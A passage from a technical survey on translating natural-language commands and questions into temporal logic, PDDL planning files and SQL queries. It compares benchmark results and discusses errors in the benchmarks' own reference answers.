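With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 43.8% to 88.4%. Accuracy was 65.2% without the tree and 58.9% when the model produced the whole tree from a single prompt, so the gradual splitting mattered as much as the tree itself. On short academic examples, Req2LTL did no better than NL2TL. Ma and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show whether current models still need both the tree and the gradual splitting.

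Fixed rules sometimes resolve ambiguities in ways a user wouldn't want. Req2LTL puts G in front of any requirement that has no scope word. That is sensible for "the valve closes above 50 degrees", which should always hold. Applying the rule literally to the corridor clause gives G (¬in_corridor U alarm_off), which is equivalent to the "whenever" rule plus a condition that the alarm must be off infinitely often.

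Schön and colleagues' classifier, the faster version of their translator described earlier, goes further and generates no text. It reads the command once and answers every question in a catalogue of patterns at the same time. For the corridor clause, the questions would be whether the command contains an "avoid until", which place the robot must avoid, and what ends the ban. A program then puts the answers into the template ¬a U b. The template uses the strong until, so whoever wrote the catalogue has chosen that reading for every user.

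A second version handles nested formulas that no catalogue covers. It starts with one empty slot and chooses a symbol to fill it. If the symbol is an operator, new slots open below it. For the "whenever" formula, the correct choices would be G, then →, then ¬ on each side, and finally `alarm_off` and `in_corridor`. A wrong choice near the top affects everything below it.

These translators use a model with 421 million parameters, which is small enough to run on the robot itself. The catalogue version takes about 0.06 seconds per command on an older laptop and about a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. The version for nested formulas takes 7.5 seconds on the Pi. Both versions produced identical formulas on the two machines in every test. By contrast, between 1% and 16% of the formulas from small language models fine-tuned for comparison changed when the same model moved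 from the laptop to the Pi, so laptop tests don't fully predict what such a model will produce on the robot. The formulas change because the two processors add the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can decide between two tokens that are almost tied.

### How accurate the translators are

The table gives the best VLTL-Bench result for each step.

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
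|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting (overlap with the correct phrases) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translating correctly lifted text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding, per proposition | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| Grounding, whole sentence correct | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| All steps together | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

NL2TL's fine-tuned T5 got perfect scores, but this may be mostly because it had learned the 43 templates that all the benchmark's sentences come from. The best prompted model, GPT-4.1-mini, got about 90% of the lifted sentences right.

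One wrong proposition makes the whole formula wrong, so grounding errors accumulate. Giving the model a full list of the objects and actions in the setting often made grounding worse. GPT-4.1-mini fully grounded 45.8% of the traffic-light sentences when given nine solved examples, but only 15.4% when given the list and three examples. The smaller number of examples may explain the drop. As noted earlier, the models in the table were small ones from 2023 to 2025, and the last row appears to use a looser test.

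Schön and colleagues compared their translators with much stronger models on three test sets. Open APs has 678 commands for a robot that visits places, carries objects and takes photos. Unseen Patterns has 1,992 sentences about colours, with nested formulas whose structure does not occur in the training data. Mine Rover has 599 commands for a vehicle in an underground mine. A translation counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to the reference formula.

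| Translator | Open APs | Unseen Patterns | Mine Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' translators | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best fine-tuned local language model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Best local language model without fine-tuning | 57.5% | 38.0% | 33.7% |

The two frontier models came first on every benchmark, although they had no special training for the task, only rules and examples in the prompt. Their lead is largest on Open APs. It is small on Mine Rover, where the local translators had an advantage because they trained on about 22,000 commands built from the same families of patterns as the test.

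These scores don't contradict the weak grounding in VLTL-Bench, because Schön and colleagues gave every translator the candidate propositions. On Open APs, a hand-written rule had already turned "street 5" into `street_5`, so the model only had to decide where in the formula it belonged. The model didn't have to work out, for example, that a "long chair" is a bench. The language models had slightly more to do on Mine Rover, where they had to choose from all 36 of the vehicle's propositions. In a comparable test for the running example, the model would be given `in_corridor` and `alarm_off` and would only have to write the formula.

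The frontier models were each run once, and the local translators three times. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by 2.5 points on Open APs, or about 17 commands, and GPT-6 Astra ran at low effort, so the table can't be used to rank the two. Their lead over the local translators on Open APs and Unseen Patterns is too large to be explained by a lucky run.

### Errors in the reference answers

Claude Opus 5.5 got about 61 of the 678 formulas in Open APs wrong, according to the reference answers. Some of these errors can't fairly be counted against it, because typing errors and inconsistent names in the data left 1.8% of the commands, about 12, without a candidate proposition that the reference answer uses. Other errors may come from ambiguous commands.

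Saha and colleagues looked for such commands in four older datasets and found sentences like "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 stand for places. The reference answer allows the robot to visit AP2 before AP1, as long as it returns to AP2 afterwards. Saha and colleagues argue that nobody would say "first" if they meant that. The formula for the running command, F (has_sample ∧ F in_lab), also allows the robot to visit the lab before it has the sample. In other sentences, a word such as "there" could refer to either of two places.

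They removed the sentences with unclear timing and reworded those with unclear references. On a dataset of 98 sentences from the same source as Open APs, this raised the accuracy of few-shot prompting from 86.2% to 93.4%, reducing the number of errors from about 14 to between five and six. More than half of the errors were therefore disagreements about ambiguous sentences. On a second dataset, which a program had generated from eight patterns, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 97.4%. AdaRule, a method that learns rules from training examples, gained less than three points on the second dataset, apparently because it had already learned which reading the dataset uses. A model given only five examples has to guess.

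Ambiguity probably explains some of the frontier models' errors on Open APs as well, but how many is unknown, because Saha and colleagues used other models (Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5), far fewer sentences, and a version of LTL for finite runs. Unseen Patterns is harder to judge. The two frontier models scored almost the same on it, which might mean that about a quarter of the reference answers are debatable, or that both models have trouble with deep nesting. Someone would have to read the translations marked wrong to find out.

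Expert reference answers are open to dispute too. One of Ma and colleagues' spacecraft requirements sets an angle to the weighted average from two navigation modules, "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored". Shortened, the two formulas are:

```
reference   G (dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))
GPT-4o      G ((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)
```

Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's formula as wrong because it has no "until". But their formula uses the strong until, which requires one of the two exceptions to occur eventually, so a flight on which both modules work perfectly to the end would violate it. GPT-4o's "whenever" formula does not require an exception to occur and is arguably the better translation.

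A fairer benchmark would accept every reasonable reading. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, do this for one kind of ambiguity. They use a logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about. In the sentences to be translated, "every agent" may mean each agent separately or all of them acting together. Where both readings are possible, their dataset lists a formula for each.

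Outside benchmarks, the problem is likely to be worse. Saha and colleagues had two models each write two formulas for every text. All four formulas had the same meaning for 86.7% of 98 robot commands, which average nine words, but for only 25% of 108 sections of Virginia's driving laws, which average 273 words.

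## Translating tasks into planning problems

A temporal-logic formula states a rule, but a planner also needs a description of the world. To plan a robot's route to a lab, for example, it needs the rooms, the links between them, the starting position of everything, and the effects of each action. PDDL builds all of these from predicates, which are templates for facts, such as `robot-at`. The difficulty of the translation depends largely on how much of this description already exists.

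| The model writes | Others supply | What the model must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | The domain file, the objects and the starting state | The condition that the user wants at the end, in the domain file's own predicates, and whether such a condition exists |
| The whole problem file | The domain file | The goal, plus every object and every starting fact that matters |
| Both files | Often just the names of the actions | All of the above, plus the predicates and the preconditions and effects of each action |

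Liu, Jiang and colleagues introduced the method in *LLM+P* (2023). An expert writes the domain file once, GPT-4 writes a problem file for each task, a planner solves it, and GPT-4 translates the plan back into English. *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (2023), from two months earlier, focuses only on the goal. *LLM+P* was tested on 20 tasks in each of seven competition domains. With one solved example in the prompt, it solved 85% to 100% of the tasks in five domains, 20% in a sixth and none in the seventh. GPT-4 planning directly solved at most 60% of the tasks in any domain.

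Without the solved example, the system failed on every task. A sample file in the paper suggests why. GPT-4 wrote `(empty)` for the robot's free hand where the domain file has `(arm-empty)`. It had to guess this name because the prompt contained only the English description. It also left out the fact that one block is on the table, a mistake that the limited prompt doesn't explain.

### The corridor rule in PDDL

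The problem file for the running example is below. The domain file has the `move` action shown earlier and an action for picking up the sample.

```
(:objects dock storeroom corridor lab sample)
(:init (robot-at dock) (sample-at storeroom) (alarm-on)
       (linked dock storeroom) (linked storeroom dock)
       (linked storeroom corridor) (linked corridor storeroom)
       (linked corridor lab) (linked lab corridor))
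(:goal (and (robot-at lab) (carrying sample)))
```

A planner returns four steps: move to the storeroom, pick up the sample, move to the corridor, move to the lab. The robot crosses the corridor while the alarm rings, but the plan is correct for this file because the goal covers only the last state. Adding `(not (alarm-on))` to the goal would only require the alarm to be off at the end, so the robot could still cross while it rings.

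One remedy is an extra precondition on `move`:

```
(:action move :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (linked ?from ?to)
                     (or (not (restricted ?to)) (not (alarm-on))))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))
```

The problem file also needs the fact `(restricted corridor)`. Every later task in the domain inherits the precondition, which suits a permanent safety rule but not a rule the user meant for one errand.

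The other remedy is a PDDL3 constraint on the whole plan. Either of these lines could express the corridor rule:

```
(:constraints (sometime-before (robot-at corridor) (not (alarm-on))))
(:constraints (always (or (not (robot-at corridor)) (not (alarm-on)))))
```

*LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under such constraints, defines them exactly. The first line means that if the robot is ever in the corridor, the alarm was off in some earlier state, which is close to the weak until. The second must hold in every state, so it matches the "whenever" formula. The two seldom differ in classical planning, because an alarm that is off stays off unless the domain file has an action that turns it back on.

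A precondition is usually more practical than a PDDL3 constraint. A constraint does not require changing the domain file, but Fast Downward, the planner used in most of these studies, does not accept PDDL3 constraints. Most of the models that Huang and colleagues tested also wrote PDDL3 less accurately than plain PDDL.

With either remedy, the planner finds no plan, because the alarm is on at the start and no action turns it off. Bachner and Gamliel (2025), in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, set up the same situation on purpose by asking for hot soup and deleting the action that starts the microwave. Fast Downward correctly reported that the problem had no solution, but not why. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the files, found that nothing could switch the microwave on, and proposed the missing action. It also wrote a plan, which Bachner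 and Gamliel call correct, although the steps as printed run the microwave with its door open.

For the robot, the natural addition is a `wait-for-alarm` action whose effect is `(not (alarm-on))`. The planner then inserts this action before the robot enters the corridor. PDDL treats the effect as certain, so whoever executes the plan has to check the alarm panel before letting the robot continue. A `switch-off-alarm` action with the same effect would also produce a valid plan, but a robot that could reach the panel would then silence a fire alarm to deliver a sample.

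### Writing only the goal

Video-game testing is a good setting for translating only the goal. An expert describes the game's rules once in a domain file, software reads the starting state from the running game, and testers type what they want to test. Balyo and colleagues used this arrangement for their 90 goals, which span four games and four competition domains. Each model had to return either a PDDL goal or a short explanation beginning "Goal cannot be expressed".

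The scores of 92% to 96% combine errors of very different seriousness. Each model wrote a goal for 2 to 4 of the 45 requests that had no correct translation, or 4% to 9% of them. Take the request to harvest 10,000 resources within 20 minutes, which is one of the 45. If a model drops the time limit, what remains is a perfectly good goal:

```
(:goal (<= 10000 (resources p1)))
```

The planner finds a plan, the test passes, and the tester believes the time limit has held. When a model wrongly refuses, the tester at least sees the refusal and can reword the request. Besides the 18 unwarranted goals, the six models gave nine unwarranted refusals. Only about five of the 33 errors, estimated from the rounded scores, were wrong goals for requests that had a right one.

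Models might produce more unwarranted goals on a harder set of requests. All 45 inexpressible requests come from two of the games, and many are plainly not goals, such as a request to check that keyboard shortcuts work. A request with only one inexpressible clause, like the running command, is a harder test. Balyo and colleagues also counted any refusal of an inexpressible request as correct, whatever reason the model gave.

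They changed the prompt three times during development:

- To reduce unwarranted goals, they listed reasons why a request might be inexpressible: PDDL cannot state it, the domain file lacks the predicate, the objects do not exist, or the wording is too ambiguous.
- They replaced the full problem file with a list of objects, because accuracy dropped when the file was long.
- They asked for short, simple goals, because the elaborate ones were often wrong.

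The paper describes each change as an improvement but gives no scores for the earlier prompts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Even an accurate translation leaves out what the user takes for granted. In a second experiment, Bachner and Gamliel asked for an open beer on the table. Two classical planners produced a seven-step plan that leaves the fridge open, because closing it adds a step and isn't part of the goal. Claude included that step in its own plan. When they added a preference for a closed fridge to the formal task, the classical planners included the step too.

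### Writing the whole problem file

A problem file can satisfy the grammar and still be useless. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* reports separately whether a file parses and whether Fast Downward can solve it, for 1,000 tasks in 13 domains with up to 40 objects. An untrained Llama 3.1 8B wrote files that parsed for 76.3% of the tasks, but the planner's success rate was only 9.7%. Fine-tuning on matched descriptions and files raised the figures to 85.7% and 80.1%. (The paper defines the planner's rate as a share of the files that parse, but its other figures fit better if it is a share of all tasks.)

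The researchers then added a repair loop. If parsing or planning failed, the model received the error report and made small edits, up to five times. In one delivery task, the file listed the package, the truck and the destination but omitted the road between two places, so the truck could not move until the repair added the road. The full loop raised the planner's success rate by only 0.6 points for the fine-tuned Llama, and by 1.7 and 3.7 points for two other small models. A fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, had got worse with fine-tuning, and repair only restored its original performance.

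Another option is to have a script write the PDDL instead of the model. In *DUPLEX* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a small model fills in a structured list of objects, relations and goals, using only the types and predicates in the domain file, and a fixed script turns the list into a problem file. If the planner fails, GPT-4o reads its error output and edits the file. On eight competition domains, DUPLEX succeeded on 97.5% of tasks, compared with 71.9% for Liu and colleagues' method using GPT-4o. On household jobs such as laying a table, where the descriptions leave more unstated, the success rates were 83.5% and 20.0%. The small model and script alone reached 50.9% on the household jobs, so the repair step contributed much more there than it did for the fine-tuned models above.

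Benchmark descriptions usually contain one phrase for each line of PDDL, which makes translation close to copying. People describe large tasks more briefly. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, give the example of 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in a single stack, a sentence that expands into tens of thousands of lines. They have the model write a Python program that prints the problem file. Suppose the storeroom holds 400 samples on shelves A to T, 20 to a shelf:

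```
for n in range(1, 401):
    init.append(f"(on-shelf s{n} {shelves[(n - 1) // 20]})")
```

They compared the two approaches on 270 briefly worded tasks in four domains. Even the best models lost more than half their accuracy in some cases as the tasks grew when they wrote the file directly, but they stayed accurate at every size tested when they used the Python program. On large tasks in two of the domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used between 1.5 and almost 4 times as many reasoning tokens to write the file directly as it did with the program.

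However, a single mistake in a program can affect many objects. If the model wrote 25 instead of 20 in the loop above, the program would still run, but 350 of the 400 samples would be on the wrong shelf. The weaker model made an error of this kind when its loop divided children evenly among tables, although the description gave different groups. The scores measure only whether the generated file matches the reference file, because the planners often timed out or crashed on files this large. Even a perfect translation of a very large task may therefore produce no plan.

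### Errors that leave the planner running

Whether a mistake is noticed depends mainly on whether it makes the task harder or easier. The planner tends to find no plan when a mistake makes the task harder, but returns one without any warning when a mistake makes it easier. PDDL treats any fact absent from the starting state as false, which determines the effect of leaving a fact out. The examples below assume that the domain file contains the corridor precondition and the `wait-for-alarm` action.

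| Error | In the running example | Planner's output |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | The goal names `lab`, but the object list does not | An error message |
| Inconsistent predicate | `(sample-in storeroom)` instead of `(sample-at storeroom)` | An error message, or no plan if the model wrote the domain file too and declared both |
| Missing fact that an action needs | No link between corridor and lab | No plan |
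| Missing fact that blocks an action | No `(alarm-on)` | A plan that crosses the corridor at once |
| Invented fact | A link between dock and lab | A plan that drives into a wall |
| Dropped goal | No `(carrying sample)` | A plan that reaches the lab empty-handed |

The last three errors would never trigger the repair step in Hua and colleagues' system, which starts only when planning fails. They may also be more common than the others. Jiang and colleagues analysed the output of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model, on long Blocksworld descriptions. They found that 64% of the outputs had extra starting facts and 57% lacked part of the goal, but only 14% lacked starting facts. Translating one sentence at a time raised the model's accuracy at 100 blocks from 30% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash did not need this change.

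### Writing the actions as well

A model that writes the domain file has to work out the rules of the world, and its mistakes affect every task in that domain. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 106 tasks from four domains. The model receives a description of the setting and the task in ordinary language, plus the names of the actions and their essential parameters. It has to invent the predicates, preconditions and effects.

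PDDLCoder works much like a coding agent. It creates and edits both PDDL files, runs a syntax checker and Fast Downward, and chooses its next step, for up to 50 rounds. It can also request a review from a separate call to the same language model. That call receives the plan and the English description but not the PDDL, so the files cannot bias the review. At the end, a simulator with the true rules executes the plan.

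| Model | Files rejected | Valid files, no plan | Plan fails in the simulator | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reviewer | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 66 | 17 | 22 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

With the reviewer available, the six models produced 136 plans that failed in the simulator, while only 28 runs ended with valid files and no plan. This is partly because the agent receives the planner's error reports and keeps working until they stop, so the errors that remain are mostly those the planner cannot detect. In Ring and Peg, a domain that the researchers invented, models often left out the rule that a ring cannot move while another lies on top of it. The planner did not detect this omission, but the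 reviewer could spot the impossible move, and adding it raised success from 40% to 93%. In Hanoi, a similar stacking puzzle, the system solved 17 of 20 tasks without the reviewer and 15 with it. Laule and colleagues ran each set-up once, so this difference could be chance.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the tasks. Two earlier methods for writing both files, which the researchers adapted for the test, solved 45.3% and 34.9%, and direct planning solved 74.5%. Direct planning had no tools and processed about one-seventieth as much text, so the smaller budget may partly explain its lower score. It found no working plan for any task with more than 100 objects, whereas PDDLCoder solved the largest task.

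### Tasks with unknown facts

In the examples so far, the description has contained everything the planner needs. But a robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't know where all the doors are, and because PDDL treats missing facts as false, the planner treats a door the robot hasn't seen as nonexistent. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) handles this by planning in stages. The language model writes PDDL for what it has observed, the planner finds a way to an intermediate goal such as an unexplored room, and the model adds what the robot finds there to the PDDL files.

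The model can also guess facts it has not observed. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared cautious files, which contain only observed facts, with files in which the model fills every gap and the planner plans all the way to the goal. In one test of 100 tasks in nine-room buildings, the model knew which room held a coin but not how the rooms connected. Both approaches solved similar shares of the tasks. Guessing caused many more failed moves and at first reduced calls to the model only slightly. When the prompt included statistics about the layout, such as one room lying west of another 83% of the time, guessing needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious approach.

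The models wrote likely connections into the files almost as if they were certain. PDDL encourages this because its starting state cannot mark a fact as 83% likely. The statistics were accurate because they came from the test buildings, so the experiment does not show how much damage inaccurate statistics would do. In the running example, a wrong guess about a door makes the robot take a detour, but a wrong guess that the alarm is off sends it into the corridor. A translator could reasonably guess at doors and still be required to read the alarm panel.

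But in a second test, with household tasks, the cautious PDDL files led to more failed attempts than the guessed ones. The researchers also tried starting with guesses and switching to caution after a set number of failures. In the coin tasks, this was a reasonable compromise for two of the three models writing PDDL. The third, DeepSeek-Flash, failed more often with this combination than with either approach alone, mainly because it wrote the wrong current room into the file.

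## Translating questions into database queries

A PDDL problem file has to contain every fact the planner will use. A database already holds its facts, so the model only has to translate the question, usually into SQL. The model could read a table of forty samples and answer directly, but this is rarely practical because it can't read a table of forty million rows.

### From a question to a query

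Take the question "Which shelves hold the requested samples in the storeroom?" A typical text-to-SQL system answers it in five steps:

1. It finds the tables and columns that the question needs, a step called schema linking. Here these are the `samples` table and its columns `shelf`, `room` and `status`. A careful system also looks up the stored values and discovers that the storeroom appears as "B-014".
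2. It writes the query, often after drafting a plan in words.
3. It runs the query.
4. If the database returns an error message, the model uses the message to repair the query.
5. It produces several candidate queries in this way and picks one, for instance a query whose result comes up most often.

Schema linking is hardest in large databases. In XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, a benchmark built from company data, a single database often has more than 1,000 columns. ReFoRCE, an agent from Hao AI Lab, compresses the table descriptions to fit in the prompt and explores the columns step by step to learn what they contain.

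Many systems leave out some of the steps. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) lists the components of 13 leading systems on BIRD, the other main benchmark. Ten have a separate schema-linking step, eight repair their queries, and seven choose among candidate queries.

Chaturvedi, Chadha and Bindschaedler (2025), in *SQL-of-Thought*, tested their system with Claude 3 Opus on 100 questions. The full system got 95 right, compared with 90 without the written plan and 85 without the repair loop. However, as the paper describes it, the loop starts whenever the result differs from the reference answer. A real user has no reference answer, so the loop would probably help less in practice.

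### Errors the database cannot report

If the model writes `shelf_no` when the column is named `shelf`, the database rejects the query and returns an error that names the unknown column. A missing bracket also causes an error. Even older models rarely make such mistakes. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that 95% to 99% of the queries generated by Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini were valid SQL. Most of the failures were valid queries with the wrong meaning, which produce no error message to help the model correct them.

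Suppose a shop numbers its customers 1 to 4. Its orders table has three rows, with the customer numbers 1, 2 and an empty value, perhaps from a sale at the counter. The manager asks, "Which customers have never ordered?" A natural translation is:

```
SELECT id FROM customers
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders);
```

This query returns no rows, so the manager concludes that every customer has ordered. The cause is the empty value, which SQL calls NULL. PDDL treats a missing fact as false, but in SQL a comparison with a missing value is neither true nor false. Its result is "unknown". For customer 3, the condition works out as follows:

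```
3 NOT IN (1, 2, NULL)
  = (3 <> 1) AND (3 <> 2) AND (3 <> NULL)
  = true AND true AND unknown
  = unknown
```

WHERE keeps a row only if its condition is true, so customer 3 drops out, and so does customer 4. A different query gives the answer that the manager expects:

```
SELECT c.id FROM customers c
WHERE NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT 1 FROM orders o WHERE o.customer_id = c.id);
```

For customer 3, the inner query looks for orders with the customer number 3. Comparing 3 with NULL again gives "unknown", so the order with the empty value doesn't match. The inner query finds nothing, NOT EXISTS is true, and the full result is customers 3 and 4. (Even this answer assumes that neither of them placed the order with no customer number.)

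Testing can easily miss the difference, because both queries return the right customers as long as every order has a customer number. Once someone saves an order without one, the NOT IN query returns nothing.

### Execution accuracy and current scores

Most text-to-SQL benchmarks measure execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the reference query. This is fairer than comparing the text of the queries, since many queries can answer the same question. But a wrong query may return the right result by coincidence on the particular data used for the comparison. When Zhu and Choi examined matching results as a training signal, they found an average false-positive rate of 32.8%.

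*A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes BIRD, a collection of 12,751 questions with reference queries, covering 95 databases from fields such as hockey and healthcare. Many questions come with a hint that explains a term or a formula. BIRD has a public development set, called Dev, and a hidden test set. Spider 2.0-Snow, the most widely reported version of Spider 2.0, has 547 questions about databases on Snowflake, a cloud service.

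| Benchmark | Date | System | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, test set | July 2023 | GPT-4 | 54.9% |
| BIRD, test set | July 2024 | Distillery with GPT-4o | 71.8% |
| BIRD, test set | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, without a pipeline | 70.4% |
| BIRD | 2026 | Gemini-SQL2 | 80.0% |
| BIRD, test set | – | Data engineers and database students | 93.0% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | leaderboard of 31 May 2026 | Spider-Agent with GPT-4o | 13.0% |
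| Spider 2.0-Snow | leaderboard of 31 May 2026 | Native mini, in first place | 90.3% |

The Gemini-SQL2 score is Google's own figure, made public through The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Google had not published a paper on the system then. In the same comparison, GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%.

These scores suggest that the best systems are still well behind people on BIRD but answer nine out of ten questions correctly on the harder benchmark. The reference queries may partly explain this odd result.

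### The audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

In January 2026, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reported errors in more than half of the examples that a University of Illinois team had checked in the two benchmarks. The team used an agent built on OpenAI's o3 to examine each example. The agent could take up to 30 steps, testing parts of the reference query against the database, and then wrote a report. Two of the four researchers independently checked every flagged example, and all four discussed their disagreements. They also searched for similar mistakes elsewhere in the same databases and included errors that Arcwise, a data company, had found earlier.

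One study found errors in 263 of the 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set. In Spider 2.0-Snow, it could check only the 121 examples with public reference queries, and 76 of those (62.8%) had errors. The most common cause in both benchmarks was a misunderstanding of the data or its structure.

| Question | What the reference query does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
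| Which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12? | Uses the enrolment column for "K-12" | K-12 includes kindergarten |
| What was the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75, longitude 51.5? | Gives the latitude first to a function that expects the longitude | It looks in Ukraine instead of the Persian Gulf |
| Which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix? | Sorts the lap times as text | As text, "11:00" comes before "2:05" |

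The lap-time query also shows how execution accuracy can miss an error. The original data contained no lap that exposed the faulty sorting, so the wrong query returned the same driver as the correct one. Jin and Zhu added an invented lap of just over eleven minutes, which makes the results differ.

The 52.8% covers examples with any fault, including 78 with an ambiguous question, so it doesn't mean that half of the reference queries return a wrong result. Other teams that corrected the full Dev set of 1,534 examples changed fewer. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412, or 27%. For *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026), three language models had to agree before the researchers accepted a reference query automatically, and 1,193 passed. That method could miss errors that models and people both tend to make. *SALUS* (2026) describes a system for finding such errors automatically.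 It includes a hand-checked set in which 166 of 298 examples are wrong, but some were chosen because they had errors. One faulty example asks for the accounts of certain clients, but its reference query ends in `LIMIT 1`, so it returns a single account even when several tie.

### Sixteen systems on corrected questions

To find out how much the errors matter, Jin and Zhu randomly sampled 100 examples from BIRD Dev and corrected 48 of them. They changed the reference query in 41 examples, the question in 19 and the hint in 17, with some overlap. Then they ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions.

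Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to fifth, while GSR fell from fourth to 13th even though its score improved slightly. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. The ranking on the uncorrected 100 examples correlated much better with the ranking on the full Dev set, at 0.85, so the sample was not unusual.

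Many of the answers that CHESS had lost marks for were right. In 12 of its newly accepted answers, only the reference query had changed, and in 11 of those, the query CHESS had written for the original set already matched the corrected reference. In five of the 12, the annotators had left DISTINCT out of a count. For example, a query that counts customers in an orders table must use `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` to count a customer with three orders only once. Some other systems had made the same mistake and received credit for it.

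With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about nine points, so the new ranking is also imprecise. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and CHESS has since fallen far behind, with a score of 1.3% on the Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard.

### Revised benchmarks and corrected scores

Jin and Zhu audited the version of 20 August 2025, and the Spider team updated the benchmark's reference queries on 29 October. XLANG Lab says the team also repaired the scoring program and updated the affected leaderboard scores that day. The 62.8% error rate therefore describes an outdated version, and the current rate may be lower.

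*Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, the first version of the audit by Jin, Choi and colleagues, found errors in 80 of the 121 examples. It used the questions as they stood before 13 July 2025, when the Spider team reworded some to remove ambiguities. The later audit used the reworded questions and still found errors in 76 examples, so the rewording seems to have made little difference.

If many reference answers are still wrong, a score of 90.3% is hard to interpret, because a system would have to reproduce some of the errors to get it. In seven of the 121 examples, for instance, the reference query deletes quotation marks from the result, which the question doesn't mention. Jin and Zhu report that the scoring program rejected answers that kept them. A team that could compare its output with the released answers could learn such quirks. XLANG Lab announced in December 2024 that it was releasing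 all the gold answers for self-evaluation, although a later project page mentions only some of them. A system might also have reached 90.3% without learning the quirks, because the October update may have fixed most of the errors and some faulty queries may still return the right result.

Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* examines 32 answers from the company's own work on Spider 2.0-Snow that didn't match the reference, and attributes 28 of the mismatches to the benchmark. In 20 cases the reference answer predated a change in the live data, in five the query relied on features of another database engine, and in three the data was no longer available. The other four were faults in the company's own queries, one of which contained hard-coded values. The company has an interest in blaming the benchmark, but it published a cause for each of the 32 cases. If every system that actually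 queries the database fails those 28 questions, such a system can score at most about 95%.

BIRD has also revised its questions. A team led by five PhD researchers reviewed every example for a new Dev set dated 6 November. In the baseline results from BIRD (2025), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 69.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 64.0%. These scores are no higher than those of older systems on the original set, so removing errors doesn't automatically raise scores into the eighties.

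Zhu and Choi, who both worked on the audit, obtained much higher scores on two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. In one, the questions, hints and queries were corrected, and in the other, only the queries were. Their system is a version of the open model Kimi-K2.6, trained on 2,500 examples that experts had checked, and it uses none of the usual pipeline steps. It scored 93.8% on the fully corrected version and 91.4% on the other. OpenSearch, a pipeline running on GPT-5.2, scored about 88% and 83%.

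Clean training data seems to explain much of the improvement. The experts had found errors in 61% of the training examples, and a second model scored 11 to 16 points higher on the two corrected sets when trained on the checked data instead of the original. Zhu and Choi call their result human-level because people score 92.96% on BIRD, but that score comes from the hidden test set, whose reference answers may also have errors. Nobody has reported how well people do on the corrected questions.

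### Ambiguous and unanswerable questions

Users will keep asking ambiguous questions even after a benchmark has been corrected to remove them. In an example from Emergence AI, the question is how many days passed between the first visit and first purchase of each website visitor who bought something in February 2017. The company counts 11 ambiguities in it, including the time zone. If a visitor arrives at 23:30 in London and buys something an hour later, one day has passed by the London calendar. In California, both events fall on the same afternoon, so the answer is zero. The company says its questions had 10 to 12 ambiguities on average, though the number depends on how finely one divides them.

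*NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends that benchmarks mark questions that have several valid interpretations. The BIRD team considers ambiguity a normal feature of language and plans to test whether systems can resolve it by asking the user. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, 2026) reports such a test with a simulated user. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks when the conversation followed a fixed pattern, and 17.00% when the model could decide when to ask a question or explore the database. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the tasks are harder than BIRD's in other ways, so ambiguity explains only part of these low scores.

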